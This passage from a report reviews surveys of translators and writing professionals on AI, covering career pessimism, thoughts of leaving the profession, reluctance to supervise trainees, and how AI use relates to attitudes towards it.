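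Yet 48 percent of the British freelancers were unlikely to recommend translation as a career, and only 26.5 percent were likely to. About 70 percent of their comments on future prospects were negative, and nearly three-quarters of respondents said working conditions had got worse. Forty percent thought the public saw translators as unimportant, while 5.6 percent thought it saw them as important or very important. One respondent described the popular image of the job as "photocopying between languages".

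Penet and colleagues argue that translators' love of the work may hide how bad the job has become, because people who enjoy translating put up with poor pay and insecurity. This is plausible, and three respondents said that enjoying the work mattered more to them than pay. But 52.8 percent were also satisfied with their working conditions when asked directly, so the impression given by the written comments may be too negative. People with a complaint tend to write more, and the researchers sorted the comments using a job-quality framework they did not have in mind when they wrote the questions.

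The survey is also three years old. Few of these translators can have used an LLM much by October 2023, so their remarks about AI were mostly predictions, and their complaints about technology mostly concerned machine translation. They feared that post-editing would take over and leave less room for creativity. Chechelnitsky and colleagues compare that change to sewing a single seam instead of making a whole garment. If post-editing has since spread to more translators, the share who find the work fulfilling may have fallen, but nobody seems to have repeated the question.

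### Who is thinking of leaving?

The late 2025 Quebec survey by Bowker and Rodrigues, which also has the most recent figures on leaving the profession, found that 44 percent of respondents had mixed feelings about AI in translation. Only 4 percent had no strong feeling.

The researchers asked whether people were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools, including machine translation. Of the 197 who answered, 104 (52.8 percent) said no, 58 (29.4 percent) said yes and 35 (17.8 percent) were undecided.

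British translators seemed somewhat more settled a year earlier. In the survey by Sakamoto and colleagues, 66 percent expected to stay for at least five more years. Bowker and Rodrigues consider the Quebec results starker, but the questions differ. The Quebec question named AI as the reason, whereas a 63-year-old British translator might, for reasons unrelated to AI, have doubted they would stay another five years. In France in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, 9 percent of translators were considering a change of career and another 15 percent planned to make translation a smaller part of their work.

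People who think about leaving may not do so, especially if they have decades of experience in one trade, as many of the Quebec respondents do. For some of them, leaving may mean retiring early. But the survey could not reach anyone who had already left the association. In addition, 110 people answered the question about their feelings but not the later one about leaving, and their answers could have raised or lowered the result.

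Most of the Quebec translators had plans for staying in the profession. They most often chose to specialise or take more training, and many wanted to offer other services or explain the value of human translation to clients. Specialising would be a change for them, since general translation was the field they listed most often. By contrast, nearly three-quarters of freelancers surveyed in Belgium and Switzerland called themselves specialists.

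Mao and Zheng's interviewees also mostly responded by improving their own skills. Sixty-three percent were working on their AI skills because they assumed their main competitors were colleagues who used AI well, and 56 percent were strengthening their language, cultural or subject knowledge. Only 22 percent tried to teach the public about AI's limits. Better skills may help translators compete with each other, but they don't persuade clients who have stopped looking for translators to hire one.

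### Who will train the newcomers?

Translators used to learn on general, straightforward texts, such as letters and company newsletters. More experienced colleagues corrected their mistakes, and the beginners moved on to harder work. Machines now translate many of those straightforward texts, so beginners have less to practise on and employers have less reason to hire them.

An example with invented figures shows how the incentive to take on trainees has changed. Suppose an experienced translator needs three hours to translate an easy text, or two hours to correct a trainee's version and explain the corrections. Using the trainee saves an hour. Now suppose the translator can correct a machine draft of the same text in one hour. The translator then loses an hour by using the trainee instead, even if the trainee works for nothing. The trainee may be very valuable in three years, but could be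 working for someone else by then.

Bowker and Rodrigues looked for signs of this reluctance by asking how AI tools had affected people's willingness to supervise student placements. For 148 of the 196 who answered, the question did not apply. The other 48 replied as follows:

| Willingness to supervise students | Translators | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|---|
| No longer willing | 13 | 27.1% |
| Less willing | 10 | 20.8% |
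| Equally willing | 18 | 37.5% |
| More willing | 7 | 14.6% |

Nearly half were less willing or no longer willing to supervise placements. With only 48 people, the true share could be from about 34 to 62 percent, even if the sample were random. Even a partial decline in willingness could cause problems in Quebec, where degrees that lead to the title of certified translator must include a placement. A shortage of supervisors would keep students out of the profession however well they translate.

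Public money could help pay for trainees. A Canadian programme may pay up to half the cost of hiring a young worker, or up to 70 percent at a non-profit organisation. In the example above, that would cover part of the trainee's wages but not necessarily the supervisor's lost hour. Universities can also run simulated translation agencies, in which students manage projects, translate, and revise one another's work. These do not need outside supervisors, but they take a lot of teachers' time.

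Beginners could instead learn by correcting machine drafts, but this requires judgement they have not yet acquired. In the experiment with GPT-5's French translations, master's students left about half or more of the errors uncorrected. One of Chechelnitsky and colleagues' interviewees described students who take the first meaning in the dictionary, which is often wrong for the period or the kind of text. A model will often give them the right meaning, but they still have to learn why it is right in order to notice the model's mistakes.

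Varanasi and colleagues describe writing professionals who no longer worked on skills they considered underdeveloped, because AI could fill the gap. A newcomer who does this could end up with few skills of their own, since most of their skills are still weak, while a veteran would still have many strong ones.

None of these studies followed beginners over time, and the Quebec survey reached hardly any, so there is still little evidence of a lost generation. Student numbers in Canadian translation programmes are falling, which may mean that young people are deciding against the profession. The drop also means that fewer students need placements. If experienced translators retire before enough people replace them, the shortage will appear first in fields that take a long time to learn, such as law and medicine.

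### How do editors and copywriters feel?

The Gotham survey has the best figures on how people who write and edit for a living regard AI. Bernoff compared the answers of people who used it to different degrees in August and September 2025:

| Share of writing professionals | Advanced users | Basic users | Dabblers | Non-users | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call AI a positive force for the profession | 57% | 45% | 25% | 3% | 25% |
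| Say AI has improved their career prospects | 48% | 27% | 15% | 2% | 17% |
| Are very or extremely concerned that AI text makes experienced writers seem less valuable | 53% | 66% | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Have considered giving up their career because of AI | 22% | 27% | 26% | 24% | 25% |

Advanced users and non-users disagree sharply about AI itself, but have considered quitting about equally often. Despite their optimism, half of the advanced users expect opportunities for writers to shrink within five years, while 36 percent expect them to grow. They are also the most likely to say that managers or clients expect more work from them in the same time (37 percent, compared with 16 percent of non-users).

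Bernoff does not report these attitudes separately for editors and copywriters, but the survey's figures on AI use allow a rough estimate. If people in each trade feel the same as other respondents who use AI as much as they do, about 12 percent of copy editors would call AI a positive force, compared with about 24 percent of content editors and 25 percent of copywriters. The figure for copy editors is lower because two-thirds of them don't use AI. On the same assumption, about a quarter of each group would have considered quitting. The estimate could be wrong if, for example, copy editors who use AI dislike it more than other users do.

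Some comments do not fit the estimate well. A content editor who used AI every week predicted "total decimation" of the profession, a forecast one might expect from someone who refused to use AI.

The writers surveyed by Varanasi and colleagues differed in how AI affected the effort they put into their work. A healthcare copywriter on contract to an agency that required AI said they put less energy into the job because AI took some of the "spark" out of the process. Another copywriter, in the technology industry, was putting more effort into brand voice and emotional storytelling, and thought these skills had become more valuable. An editor in advertising, whose writers now drafted with AI, was "almost putting in more effort than before to humanize the copy". The agency's requirement may explain part of the contrast between the two copywriters.

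Many of these writers saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator, much like the mixed feelings in Quebec. When the researchers sorted the 403 writers into four groups, the largest, with 146 people, scored high on both. This does not show how common the combination is among writers generally, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and negative views.

Writers who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into their skills since it arrived, including writing, thinking and dealing with people. Those who saw it as a collaborator did not report less effort, and they reported more effort on thinking skills. These data don't support Varanasi and colleagues' suggestion that collaboration leads to a long-term decline in skills. The survey measured effort, not ability, so writers who reported more effort could still be losing skill.

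### Does using AI change people's minds about it?

Bernoff scored respondents on how much they used AI and how favourably they viewed it, and found a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores. Differences in use therefore account statistically for about half of the differences in attitude (0.7² = 0.49), far more than anything in Mao and Zheng's model of identity. This is less surprising given that Bernoff included non-users, who hold the most negative views, and measured opinions of AI instead of people's feelings about their own jobs.

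The fact that users like AI more than non-users do doesn't show that using it makes people like it, although Bernoff does advise writers who use it little to try more. The same gap can appear when nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 writers, half like AI and half dislike it. Forty of the 50 who like it choose to use it, and ten of the 50 who dislike it use it because a client insists. As a result, 80 percent of the 50 users like AI, compared with 20 percent of the 50 non-users.

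Some attitudes clearly do come before use. A speechwriter who had never used AI called it a "sociopathic plagiarism machine", and many people who refuse it on principle object to how companies trained the models, which practice with the tools would not change. The copy editor who called the tools unreliable, by contrast, formed that opinion after testing them a few times, and rarely went back. People with such bad experiences end up among the non-users, so the remaining heavy users are largely those for whom the tools worked.

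Frequent use of AI and a favourable opinion of it may also both come from the kind of work a person does. A content marketer who needs ten headlines by noon has more chances to find AI useful than a copy editor whose authors want their sentences left alone.

Attitudes towards AI probably both influence its use and result from it, but the published figures are not enough to determine how strong each effect is. Separating the two would take a survey of the same people every year, or an experiment that gave a good tool and some training to a random half of a group of willing non-users. Even if trying AI won over some sceptics, it might not make them more confident about staying in their profession, since 22 percent of advanced users had considered giving up their careers, almost the same share as among people who rarely or never use it.
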